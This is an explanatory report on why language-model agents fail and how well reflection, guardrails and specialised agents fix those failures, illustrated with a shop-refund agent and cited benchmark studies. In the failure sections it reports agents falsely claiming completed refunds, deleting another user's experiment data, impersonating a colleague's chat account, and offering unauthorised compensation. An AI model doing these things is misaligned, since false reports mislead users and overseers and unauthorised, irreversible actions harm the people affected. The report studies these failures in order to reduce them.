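# Reflection, Anticipatory Reflection, Guardrails and Specialised Agents: How Well They Fix Agent Failures

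## Agents, how they fail, and four proposed remedies

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a database query. A program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task ends. Agents write software, operate computers and answer customers. They also fail in ways that a chatbot answering a single question cannot. They repeat steps that have already failed, misuse tools, work on the wrong task, break rules in their instructions and report success when they have failed.

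Researchers and developers commonly propose four remedies. An agent can reflect after a failure and try again. It can look for errors before it acts. A separate component, a guardrail, can check its actions and block the bad ones. Several specialised agents can share the work. Each remedy acts at a different point in the loop, and each relies on assumptions that hold for only some failures.

### The agent loop

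A language model on its own only turns text into more text. A developer makes it an agent by surrounding it with prompts, tools, memory and code, together called a scaffold. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the parts with an agent that books airline tickets, in which the model plans, a tool unit calls the airline's systems, a perception unit interprets seat maps and prices, and a memory stores what the agent has seen and done.

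Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) describe the cycle in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The agent receives an observation, which shows only part of the state of the world. It updates its memory from that observation, its earlier reasoning and the outcome of its last action. It then writes out its reasoning, picks an action based on it, and gets feedback from the environment, which starts the next round. Because the memory carries earlier reasoning forward, a mistake in one round is part of the input to the next.

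Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent, and a customer writes, "I'd like my money back for the kettle I bought in spring. The lid has cracked." The order also contained a toaster and some mugs. The shop refunds any item within 60 days. After that, it refunds only faulty goods, asks for a photograph, and returns the money to the original card. The agent has tools to search orders, read the policy, issue a refund, message the customer and hand the case to a human.

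A sound run goes roughly like this. The agent searches the customer's orders and sees two from spring. It opens both and finds the kettle in the older one, now 140 days old. It reads the policy, sees that the 60 days have passed, and asks for a photograph. Once the customer sends one, the agent refunds only the kettle, rereads the order to make sure the refund appears there, and only then tells the customer.

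An agent's trajectory is the full record of its observations, reasoning and actions. A trial is one complete attempt, after which a tester may reset the shop's database. Benchmarks for service agents, such as tau2-bench, score a trial mainly by its end state. The final database and the required messages must match a specification, as *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes.

### Six ways to get a refund wrong

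*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent errors by where they arise: in the agent's memory, reflection, planning or action, or in the surrounding system. Its dataset holds 200 failed trajectories, half from simulated household tasks and the rest from web shopping and general assistant tasks. Larger schemes followed, including the one in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which groups 88 kinds of mistake into ten families and uses them to classify 6,967 mistakes from software engineering and computer use. The table matches six failures that could spoil the refund to the nearest category in each scheme.

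| Failure | In the refund case | Zhu and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread task | Refunds the whole order | No type of its own; nearest is planning | Misread the goal (reasoning) |
| Poor plan | Issues the refund before looking up the order's age | Planning | Skipped a step (planning) |
| Wrong tool call | Calls the refund tool with the toaster's item number | Action: parameter error | Wrong parameters or wrong target (action) |
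| Repeated loop | Searches the same order number again after "not found" | Reflection: progress misjudgment | Repeated same action (action) |
| Broken policy | Pays without asking for a photograph | Planning: constraint ignorance | Ignored a constraint (planning) |
| False report of success | Tells the customer the money is on its way when no refund exists | Reflection: outcome misinterpretation | Premature "done" (termination) |

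Service agents often fail because they lack information or misread a request. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, read 39 failed retail runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and labelled the first error from which each run did not recover. A third of the runs failed because the agent lacked information it needed at that moment, for example if it had to guess which of two spring orders the customer meant. Another 15% failed because the agent misread the customer's goal and planned for the wrong one. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reports that service agents also tend to trust what a customer tells them without checking it, and to take an irreversible action on one item before checking whether the rest of the request still needs attention.

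A failed tool call is not always the agent's fault. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) point out that the same symptom can come from an argument the agent invented, an outage in the service it called, or a garbled response it did not validate. An agent that reflects on an outage will find nothing in its own reasoning to correct. Li, Bahsoon and Chen extracted 1,196 failure episodes from the code-hosting site GitHub, and failures of external tools and services were the largest type, at 26%. People report the failures they can see, so that share is a poor guide to how often such failures occur in practice.

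When an agent keeps retrying a call and ignores the error message, Li and colleagues classify the loop as a failure of self-regulation, which suggests retry limits and monitoring as remedies. A loop can also look like reasonable waiting. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. A cap on the number of turns would have ended the run sooner but would not have helped the agent find the code.

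A policy violation is harder to spot, because the customer may still get what they asked for. An unsafe completion is a run that reaches its goal but breaks a constraint on the way. Rahman and colleagues describe a run that the benchmark scored as solved even though the agent had deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent had run out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the experiment.

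Agents also sometimes report actions they never completed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed tau2-bench runs from eight model families and counted those in which the closing message claimed a completed action that had not happened. These made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently. Three domains are too few to show that the independent check causes the difference. *ProbeAgent* (2026) documents two similar failures, in which agents treat a transfer to a human as completion or plan the necessary call but never issue it.

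The most visible of these failures often result from earlier mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' data, faulty actions make up 45% of all mistakes, but only about a third of those actions are new errors; the rest follow from an earlier mistake. Reasoning and planning errors account for 46% of first mistakes. A language model classified the mistakes, and a second model agreed with it reasonably well on families of error but poorly on the fine categories. The runs that Barke and colleagues labelled by hand show a similar pattern, with an invalid tool call as the decisive error in only one of 170 failures. A remedy that targets rejected commands may therefore leave the original mistake uncorrected.

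### How errors compound

Even a reliable agent fails often if its task is long enough. If a task has *N* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole run succeeds with probability *p*ᴺ. At 98% per step, a 30-step run succeeds about 55% of the time, and a 60-step run about 30%. To complete 30-step runs 90% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.65% per step.

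The same arithmetic gives a first test for any remedy. A check that caught and corrected half of all wrong steps would raise reliability from 98% to 99% per step, and from 55% to 74% over 30 steps. But if the check also made one correct step in a hundred wrong, almost all of the gain would vanish, because correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

Independence is a rough assumption, and it can make the formula too pessimistic or too optimistic. The formula is too pessimistic when agents recover from mistakes. The software-engineering agents that Rahman and colleagues studied still solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake, helped by failing tests and error messages. Computer-use agents, which had poorer feedback, did so 19% of the time. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) compared the formula's predictions with results on long chains of dependent software calls. GPT-5.5 passed single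 segments 94.9% of the time, from which the formula predicts a pass rate of about 35% for chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of them. Lenient grading explains part of the gap, since the benchmark does not recheck every intermediate result.

Errors also cluster. In software engineering, Rahman and colleagues found that the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Some of that difference may reflect hard tasks, in which every step is risky, rather than one error causing another. At those rates, roughly 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If errors occurred independently at that rate, about 23% of 30-step runs would be error-free, compared with about 40% with clustering. For the same overall error rate, clustering produces more error-free runs but also more that go badly wrong. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) also finds this pattern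 in the literature.

Steps may also become more likely to fail as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the open model Qwen3 30B solved 76% of short tasks. If steps failed independently, it would have solved 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it solved 22%. *p*ᴺ is therefore a useful baseline but a poor forecast for any particular agent.

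### Where each remedy acts and what it assumes

In anticipatory reflection, the agent considers what could be wrong with a plan or action before committing to it. For example, before sending a call to refund £40 for a kettle, it considers whether it has checked the order's age and whether the policy requires a photograph. This suits irreversible actions. It works only if the agent can recognise the error from what it already knows or can look up, and then acts differently. A model that misread the customer's message may well misread it again on review. In the annotations of Wang and colleagues, evidence against the error was already in the trajectory when the error entered in 32 of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In another 36, the evidence appeared later, too late for a check made beforehand. A language model made these annotations, and the study reports no check of them by human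 annotators.

A guardrail is a check outside the acting model that can allow, change or block an action after the model chooses it and before it is executed. A rule-based guardrail makes this decision in code. For example, it can compare the order date with today's date and refuse a late refund that has no photograph attached. A model-based guardrail uses a trained classifier or another language model to judge things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether the photograph really shows a cracked lid. Both kinds work only if they have access to the relevant facts and the agent has no other way to achieve the same effect. Neither corrects the mistaken belief behind a bad action. If the agent refunds the toaster instead of the kettle and both cost the same, the refund still satisfies every rule about dates and amounts. A guardrail can also stop an acceptable action, which is called a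 false block. After any block, the agent needs a legitimate way to continue, even if that is only handing the case to a human.

Reflection happens after an action or a whole trial. The agent writes an assessment of what went wrong and uses it to guide what it does next. For this to work, the agent must learn that it failed, ideally from external feedback such as an error message or a test result, then find the right cause and act differently because of it. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own first mistake only about one time in seven. Noticing the mistake made little difference, as computer-use agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed it and 16% when they did not. Wang and colleagues found a reason for this in the multi-agent runs they studied. Agents typically responded to trouble with a new plan that changed the next action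 but kept the false belief, so the loop returned in another form.

Reflection also depends on the agent being able to try again. A tester can reset a simulated shop, but once a real refund is sent, the money is gone. If the payment call times out and the agent retries, it writes the request again, and Wang and colleagues warn that a safeguard against duplicates may not recognise the reworded request as a repeat, in which case the customer is refunded twice.

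Specialisation divides a task among several model instances with separate prompts or contexts, which together form a multi-agent system. One agent might decide whether the kettle qualifies, another might hold the only access to the refund tool, and a third might write to the customer. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rationale: as tasks grow, the skills they require begin to compete for space and priority in a single agent's instructions. Specialisation helps only if the task splits cleanly and each handover includes everything the next agent needs. A checking agent also needs its own evidence, because one that reads only the first agent's summary ("faulty kettle, photo received") inherits any errors in it. In 10 of 59 failed runs by teams of role-playing experts, Wang and colleagues found that the manager had passed on a garbled or substituted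 task, so the team never received the real question. A separate taxonomy, MAST, covers errors of this sort, which a single agent cannot make.

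## How to tell whether a remedy worked

Evidence for a remedy usually takes the same form. Researchers run an agent on a benchmark with and without the remedy, and report that it completed more tasks with it. The remedy may be the reason, but the agent may also have had more attempts, better information or a lucky run. A reader can put six questions to any reported gain, in this order:

1. Did the baseline agent have a matched budget, meaning the same number of attempts, model calls or tokens?
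2. Did the agent have to judge for itself whether it was right, or did an oracle label (the benchmark's known correct answer) tell it?
3. Did the baseline's prompt hold the same information?
4. Does an ablation, an experiment that removes one component, show that the named component produced the gain?
5. Did the researchers run enough tasks, often enough, to rule out luck?
6. Do they report what the remedy cost and which new errors it caused?

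### What counts as success

The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that an agent completes a task in one attempt. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent gets the kettle refund right in three of five runs, then three of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes and nine contain at least one, so the estimates are 30% for pass^2 and 90% for pass@2. A programmer who can test five versions of a patch and keep one that works benefits from a high pass@5, but a shop that receives the same request from five customers and cannot take back a wrong refund needs a high pass^5.

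None of these measures reflects how the agent reached the goal. A safe success is a run that reaches the goal without breaking a constraint, but an ordinary success rate often includes unsafe completions too. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 refunds, 12 of them without the required photograph. With a guardrail, it completes 50, two of them without the photograph. The success rate falls by ten percentage points because unsafe completions drop from 12 to two, while safe successes stay at 48.

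A test of a guardrail should also count its false blocks. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that the guardrail stops. Even when this rate is low, most of the blocks can be mistakes. For example, if 20 of 1,000 refund calls are improper, a guardrail that stops 18 of them and 2% of the 980 proper calls makes about 38 blocks. More than half of those blocks are false.

### More attempts raise the score by themselves

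Reflection after a failure gives the agent another try, which helps even without reflection. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time and a checker, such as a set of software tests, tells it when to stop. Three independent attempts all fail with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, so at least one succeeds 78.4% of the time. To show that reflection helped, an agent that reflects between three trials must therefore beat 78.4%, not 40%. Without a checker, the agent has to choose among its three attempts, and choosing at random gives a success rate of only 40%.

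This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. When some tasks are much harder than others, retries gain less, because the agent spends them on tasks it will probably fail again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured a coding agent that solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, where the formula predicts 88%, and 15.5% on all five, where the formula predicts about 0.5%. For an agent that averages 40%, 78.4% is therefore the most that three independent attempts could achieve, so a fair experiment has to run the retry baseline as well as the remedy.

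Some experiments apply a remedy only to tasks that the agent has just failed, which can show a gain even if the remedy does nothing. An agent that solves each task 40% of the time will fail about 60 out of 100, and rerunning it on those 60 without any remedy will solve about 24. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found this pattern when it repeated recorded benchmark runs. Results tended to be worse the second time on tasks that had been solved and better on tasks that had been failed, while the average over all tasks hardly changed.

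Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, ran the missing baseline on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with example tests. Their retry agent called GPT-4 up to five times and stopped when the code passed the example tests. A variant called warming also made the model's output more random on later attempts. They compared both with two published agents: Reflexion, in which the model writes down why its code failed before trying again, and LATS, which reflects and also searches through alternative solutions. The table gives averages over five runs, with the cost of one run through all 164 problems.

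| GPT-4 agent | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Reflexion solved fewer HumanEval problems than plain retries and cost 55% more. Its best run scored 90.9%, below the worst retry run at 91.4%. The gap was wider with an older version of GPT-4, where Reflexion scored 80.2% and retries scored 88.8%. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had tested a new agent against these retry baselines on HumanEval, so readers could not tell from the published gains whether reflection had caused them.

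The result does not show that reflection is useless. GPT-4 solved nearly nine in ten of these problems at the first attempt, which left little for any remedy to fix. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that reflection might help on harder programming tasks. Reflexion also had the model write its own tests, so the experiment compared whole agents and did not isolate the effect of reflection.

When no checker exists, a fair baseline is to sample several independent answers and take the most common one. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared seven prompting methods with this vote, matching the total number of tokens generated, including critiques. One of the methods, Self-Refine, makes seven model calls for three rounds of criticism and rewriting. In 36 comparisons on mathematics problems, no method reliably beat the vote, and in ten the method was reliably worse. The largest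 model had only 7 billion parameters, and the methods received no external feedback, so the result is weak evidence about a capable agent that can run tests.

Even a matched budget can be hard to verify. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave one agent and a sequence of agents the same budget of "thinking" tokens, the hidden text a model writes before its answer. At the smallest budget, 100 tokens, the sequence scored 46.2% on one benchmark and the single agent scored 33.3%. But the sequence also wrote 527 visible words, compared with 138 for the single agent, so it may have done some of its reasoning outside the budget. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored higher, at 55.1% compared with 50.7% for the sequence. Researchers who claim equal budgets should therefore state what they counted.

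### What each agent knew

A benchmark's scoring program checks whether the shop's database is correct after the refund. If an experiment runs that program after every trial and asks the agent to reflect only when it has failed, the agent never spoils a correct refund and always knows when to stop, but no real shop has such a program. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier gains in reasoning disappeared when the model was not told whether its answers were correct. An experiment can fairly use feedback from outside the model if the agent will also have that feedback in real use. Error messages and tests that a programmer has already written usually qualify, but a benchmark's hidden tests do not.

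The baseline can have an unfair advantage too. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark for generating research ideas, tested a feedback loop that raised the score by 0.245 over a single run. Three independent runs, using the same amount of computing as the loop, raised it by about 0.79, but the experimenters kept only the run that the benchmark scored highest. When scores are noisy, the best of three runs will usually score higher than a single run even if its ideas are no better. The comparison casts doubt on the loop, but it does not show that an agent without access to the score would gain anything from three runs.

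A remedy can also appear to work because its prompt contains information that the original prompt lacked. Huang and colleagues re-examined a constrained writing task on which self-correction had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. The correction prompt described the task's requirements more fully than the first prompt had. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 with a single call, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. In the refund case, a reviewing agent whose prompt includes the 60-day rule will easily beat an agent that never received it, and the simplest remedy would be to give the original agent the rule.

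An agent's prompt may contain tasks from the benchmark. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that an agent supplied with tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, had some of those tasks among the worked examples in its prompt. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results. In eight runs on another benchmark, agents found the correct answers online.

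### Which component made the difference

New agents often combine a remedy with a longer prompt, more memory and extra tools. An ablation removes one of these and leaves the rest in place. If removing the reflection step also removes its model calls, the ablation can't separate the effect of reflection from the effect of extra computation. A better control keeps the extra attempt but replaces the reflection with a simple instruction to try again.

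Mirzaei's study isolates the effect of one step unusually well. One method draws eight answers from a model and asks the same model to pick the best. Mirzaei compared this with picking the most common of the same eight answers. Picking the most common answer beat the model's choice by 8.0 and 11.3 points on two benchmarks for the smallest model, but by only 2.0 and 1.3 points for the largest, too little to distinguish from chance. Because both methods used the same answers, only the selection step could have caused the difference.

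Another check is whether the component ran at all. Reflexion reflects only if the model rates its own answer as wrong, and in Mirzaei's experiments the smallest model rated all its answers as correct. It never reflected, so its score was that of a single attempt.

Correlations between what an agent does during a run and whether it succeeds are weaker evidence. Kapoor and colleagues' 2025 study found that agents that explicitly verified their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Verification may have helped, but an agent close to a solution also has more to verify than one that is far from it. Only an experiment that adds or removes the verification step can separate these explanations.

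### Is the gain larger than the noise?

A small benchmark can easily produce a five-point gain by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks an experiment needs. Researchers commonly ask for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. With those settings the formula becomes

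*n* ≈ 7.85 × *V* / *δ*²

where *δ* is the gain and *V* is the variance of the difference between the two agents' scores on a task.

Suppose a remedy raises success from 50% to 55%, so *δ* is 0.05. If the two agents run separate sets of tasks, each pass-or-fail score has a variance of about 0.25, so *V* is 0.5 and each agent needs about 1,570 tasks. If both agents run the same tasks and their results differ on 20% of them (the remedy fixes 12.5% and spoils 7.5%), *V* falls to just under 0.2, and about 625 tasks are enough. With the same rate of disagreement, a benchmark the size of HumanEval could reliably detect only gains of about ten percentage points or more.

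An agent's score also varies by chance from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent's first 93 tokens were identical, but it then searched a single file in one run and failed, and searched the whole directory in the other and solved the problem. The researchers calculate that, for agents with typical variation, detecting a two-point gain takes nine full runs per agent and detecting a one-point gain takes 36.

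Those figures concern gains on the same 500 tasks. More runs reduce the noise within each task, but researchers need a larger and more varied set of tasks to tell whether the gain would carry over to others. Scores can vary substantially both between runs and between tasks. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between repeated runs accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores, more than all the differences in how the researchers had configured the agents.

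For a company that deploys an agent, this variation is itself a fault. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so it means little without the success rate. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had risen considerably but outcomes remained inconsistent, even among the newest models. A remedy that makes an agent more consistent can therefore be valuable even if it barely changes the average success rate.

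### Cost and new errors

Nearly every remedy adds model calls or delay. Kapoor and colleagues' 2025 study compared 9 models on 9 benchmarks in 21,730 runs and recorded what each run cost. On a set of web-browsing tasks, one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. A higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

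Costs also vary between runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) repeated its baseline runs three times and found a standard deviation in cost of 2.4% to 8.4% of the average, so a 5% saving in a single run could be noise. When a remedy costs more and solves more, the useful figure for a buyer is the cost per safe success, including staff time spent on cases the agent hands over.

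New errors are easier to miss, because a benchmark may count the runs that contain them as successes. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used a language model to look for broken procedures in airline customer-service runs by GPT-5 that had received full marks. The researchers examined the 32 runs it flagged and confirmed broken procedures in 30. In some, the agent had offered compensation it had no authority to give, and in others it had misstated the cancellation rules. The researchers checked only flagged runs, so the number of violations the language model missed is unknown.

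A failure rate doesn't show how serious the failures were. Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details. Rabanser and colleagues report how often agents break rules separately from how serious the violations are, and leave both out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster.

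*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends separate figures, including compliance with rules, prohibited actions attempted and blocked, and the frequency and severity of errors. It advises testers to set a minimum acceptable result for each before the runs begin, which makes it harder to choose afterwards the one measure on which a remedy looks good.

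## Reflecting after a failed attempt

The method of reflecting between attempts comes from *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). After an agent fails, Reflexion has a language model write down what went wrong and adds that text to the prompt for the next attempt. The model's weights don't change, so the agent can learn from a failure only through the text it keeps. In Kapoor and colleagues' comparison, Reflexion solved fewer HumanEval problems than plain retries.

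### How the loop works

Reflexion has an actor, an evaluator, a self-reflection model and a memory. The actor is the agent that attempts the task. The evaluator judges the finished trial, and can be a hand-written rule, a set of tests or a second language model. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the evaluator's verdict and any earlier reflections, then writes a short diagnosis with advice for the next trial. The memory keeps only the latest one to three reflections, because more could have exceeded the context limits of 2023 models.

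```
memory = empty
repeat until the trials run out:
    reset the environment
    trajectory = actor(task, memory)
    verdict    = evaluator(trajectory)
    if verdict is success: stop
    reflection = self_reflection(trajectory, verdict, memory)
    add reflection to memory, dropping the oldest if it is full
```

The evaluator triggers the reflection and determines when the agent stops, so an evaluator error can make the agent stop with a wrong answer or lead it to change a correct one.

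Shinn and colleagues show a run from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulation. The agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, goes to desk 1, which holds both a mug and a lamp, and picks up the mug. It then looks for a lamp, apparently having lost track of the one on desk 1. At desk 2, which has no lamp, it writes that it has found one and tries twice to switch it on. Nothing happens, and the trial fails.

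In its reflection, the agent concludes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and notes that the lamp was on desk 1. In the second trial it goes straight to desk 1, again picks up the mug first, and switches on the lamp. It succeeds without following its lesson about the order. It needs only the lamp's location, which is still correct because the simulation has put everything back.

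### What the first experiments found

In ALFWorld, the simulation signals when a task is complete but not when the agent is stuck, so Shinn and colleagues wrote a simple loop detector. If the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions, the trial ended and the agent reflected. Using GPT-3, Reflexion solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. The baseline, which had the same detector and resets but no reflections, stopped improving after six or seven trials and finished about 22 percentage points lower. Both agents could retry, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gap.

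The evaluator gave the agent much more help on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Between trials, it reported whether the agent's answer exactly matched the true one. On 100 questions, accuracy rose by 12 to 25 points across three models and two ways of prompting them. GPT-4 with a Wikipedia search tool, for example, went from 39% to 51%. In a separate test, including the previous trajectory in the prompt accounted for part of the improvement, and the written reflection added another eight points.

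Such an oracle label can reveal the answer. In one printed run, the question is whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The agent answers Doherty and is told that this is wrong. In the second trial, it counts seven bands for each man but still concludes that Craig has been in more, and is marked correct.

For programming, GPT-4 wrote up to six tests for each problem and ran its code against them. If the code failed a test, the agent reflected and tried again. The benchmark's hidden tests were used only for the final score, so a real coding agent could get the same feedback. The table shows the results and two measures of how far the self-written tests could mislead the agent.

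| Benchmark | Single attempt | Reflexion | Wrong, among programs that passed their own tests | Correct, among programs that failed their own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16.3% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

On another 40 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, the score rose from 7.5% to 15%, or from three problems solved to six.

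On the Python version of MBPP, another set of short programming problems, Reflexion did worse than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to false passes, where a wrong program passes the agent's tests. The agent stops as soon as its tests pass, so it submits these programs without revising them. Even if every program had ended up passing the agent's tests, only about 84% would have been correct, which leaves little room to improve on the 80.1% that GPT-4 scored in one attempt. Reflexion still improved results on the Rust version, which had a similar false-pass rate but a lower starting score.

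However, false passes on the first attempt cannot push the score below the baseline, because a single attempt would have submitted the same wrong program. Unless the drop is just variation between runs, the agent must also have replaced correct code with wrong code. Of the MBPP programs that failed the agent's own tests, 59% were correct, and each of these failures prompted the agent to revise a working program. Shinn and colleagues considered this less dangerous than a false pass, since the agent can decide that the test is wrong and keep its code.

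### Tests and reflection, separately and together

An ablation on the 50 hard Rust problems removes the tests and the reflection in turn.

| Version | Success rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% | 30 |
| Reflection without tests | 52% | 26 |
| Tests without reflection | 60% | 30 |
| Tests and reflection | 68% | 34 |

Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its program was already right, so it had to edit every program in every round, and it solved four fewer problems than with a single attempt. Without reflection, the agent still saw compiler errors and failed tests, which exposed many mistakes, but its repairs brought no overall gain. It improved only when it had both tests and reflection, which fits the idea that an agent needs a sign that it has failed and an explanation it can act on.

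The numbers are small, though. Adding reflection to the tests solved four more problems. Even if the two versions differed on only those four, all four would favour the same version by chance one time in eight. If they differed on more problems and some of the differences cancelled out, the evidence is weaker. The ablation is a reasonable account of how the parts work together, but it does not establish how much either part contributes.

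Reflexion also had two clear failures. The first was in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues tested it on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because it showed no sign of improvement. The agent's reflections were unhelpful, and the researchers concluded that Reflexion struggles with tasks that require varied exploration, such as trying very different search terms. The second was with StarChat-beta, a weak open model that averaged 26% on HumanEval over eight runs, with or without Reflexion. Writing a useful correction seems to require a reasonably capable model.

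### Do newer models gain more from reflecting than from retrying?

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a modern replication. It compared Reflexion with retries that kept no memory of earlier failures, giving three small commercial models up to six trials per task, with the same first trial for every method. After each failed trial, the agent knew it had failed and could draw on everything it had seen. In MiniWoB, a set of short web-page tasks such as filling in a form, each new trial used a fresh version of the task so that the agent could not just memorise the answer.

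| Model | MiniWoB: retries | MiniWoB: Reflexion | WebShop: retries | WebShop: Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Reflexion did better than retries with two models and worse with the third. The largest gain was 16 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 25), for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop. Reflexion had failed on that benchmark in 2023, so the earlier failure was not a fixed limit of the method. Two newer ways of storing lessons, adapted from ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, also beat retries in some settings and did worse in others. The comparison matches the number of trials but not the number of tokens, so it doesn't account for the tokens used to write and reread the reflections.

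Bai and colleagues also reran ALFWorld and HotpotQA with GPT-4o mini. The agent wrote reflections after its failures, but the experimenters varied how often it saw them. On ALFWorld, it solved 76.1% of tasks after six trials when it always saw its reflections and 74.6% when it never did, a difference of two tasks. In 2023, the gap was 22 points after 12 trials. The model and the number of trials differ, but the biggest jump in 2023 came between the first two trials, so the shorter run is unlikely to fully explain the smaller gap.

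On HotpotQA, the agent finished at 49% with reflections and 50% without. The agent without reflections started at 36%, so retrying alone recovered 14 questions. In the original experiment, the baseline agents never solved a question on a retry after failing it the first time. That made reflection look better by comparison, but the baseline's lack of improvement did not replicate with a newer model.

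Reflection reduced repeated loops, one of the failures described at the start of this report, but avoiding a repeat usually did not lead to success. On ALFWorld, the agent exactly repeated a failed sequence of actions in about 11% of later trials when it saw its reflections and 38% when it did not. None of the exact repeats succeeded, and only 19% of the changed sequences did.

Reflection can also keep an agent focused on the wrong explanation for its failure. In one WebShop run, the agent with Reflexion stuck to its first explanation and still failed after six trials, while an agent that simply retried chose a different product and succeeded on its second trial. On ALFWorld, an agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 tasks that plain retries missed, but failed 13 that plain retries solved. Hiding the reflections in a quarter of later trials produced the best result, 81.3%, although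 the lead over plain retries could be due to chance.

Bai and colleagues built a scheduler on this finding. After each failure, a language model lists several possible plans and divides the remaining trials among them. The scheduler beat plain retries in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, though the gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could have been due to chance. These results all come from the group's own tests.

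### Feedback that names the mistake

Much stronger models also benefit from reflection when the feedback is specific. In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to write programs that solve large optimisation problems, such as deciding where to open warehouses, by a prescribed method. To pass, a program had to run, return a valid solution within 1% of the best known value, and follow the method, as judged by a language model. The models failed 119 of their 972 first attempts. After each failure, the agent made two separate series of retries. In one, it started afresh every time. In the other, it wrote a diagnosis and then revised its program.

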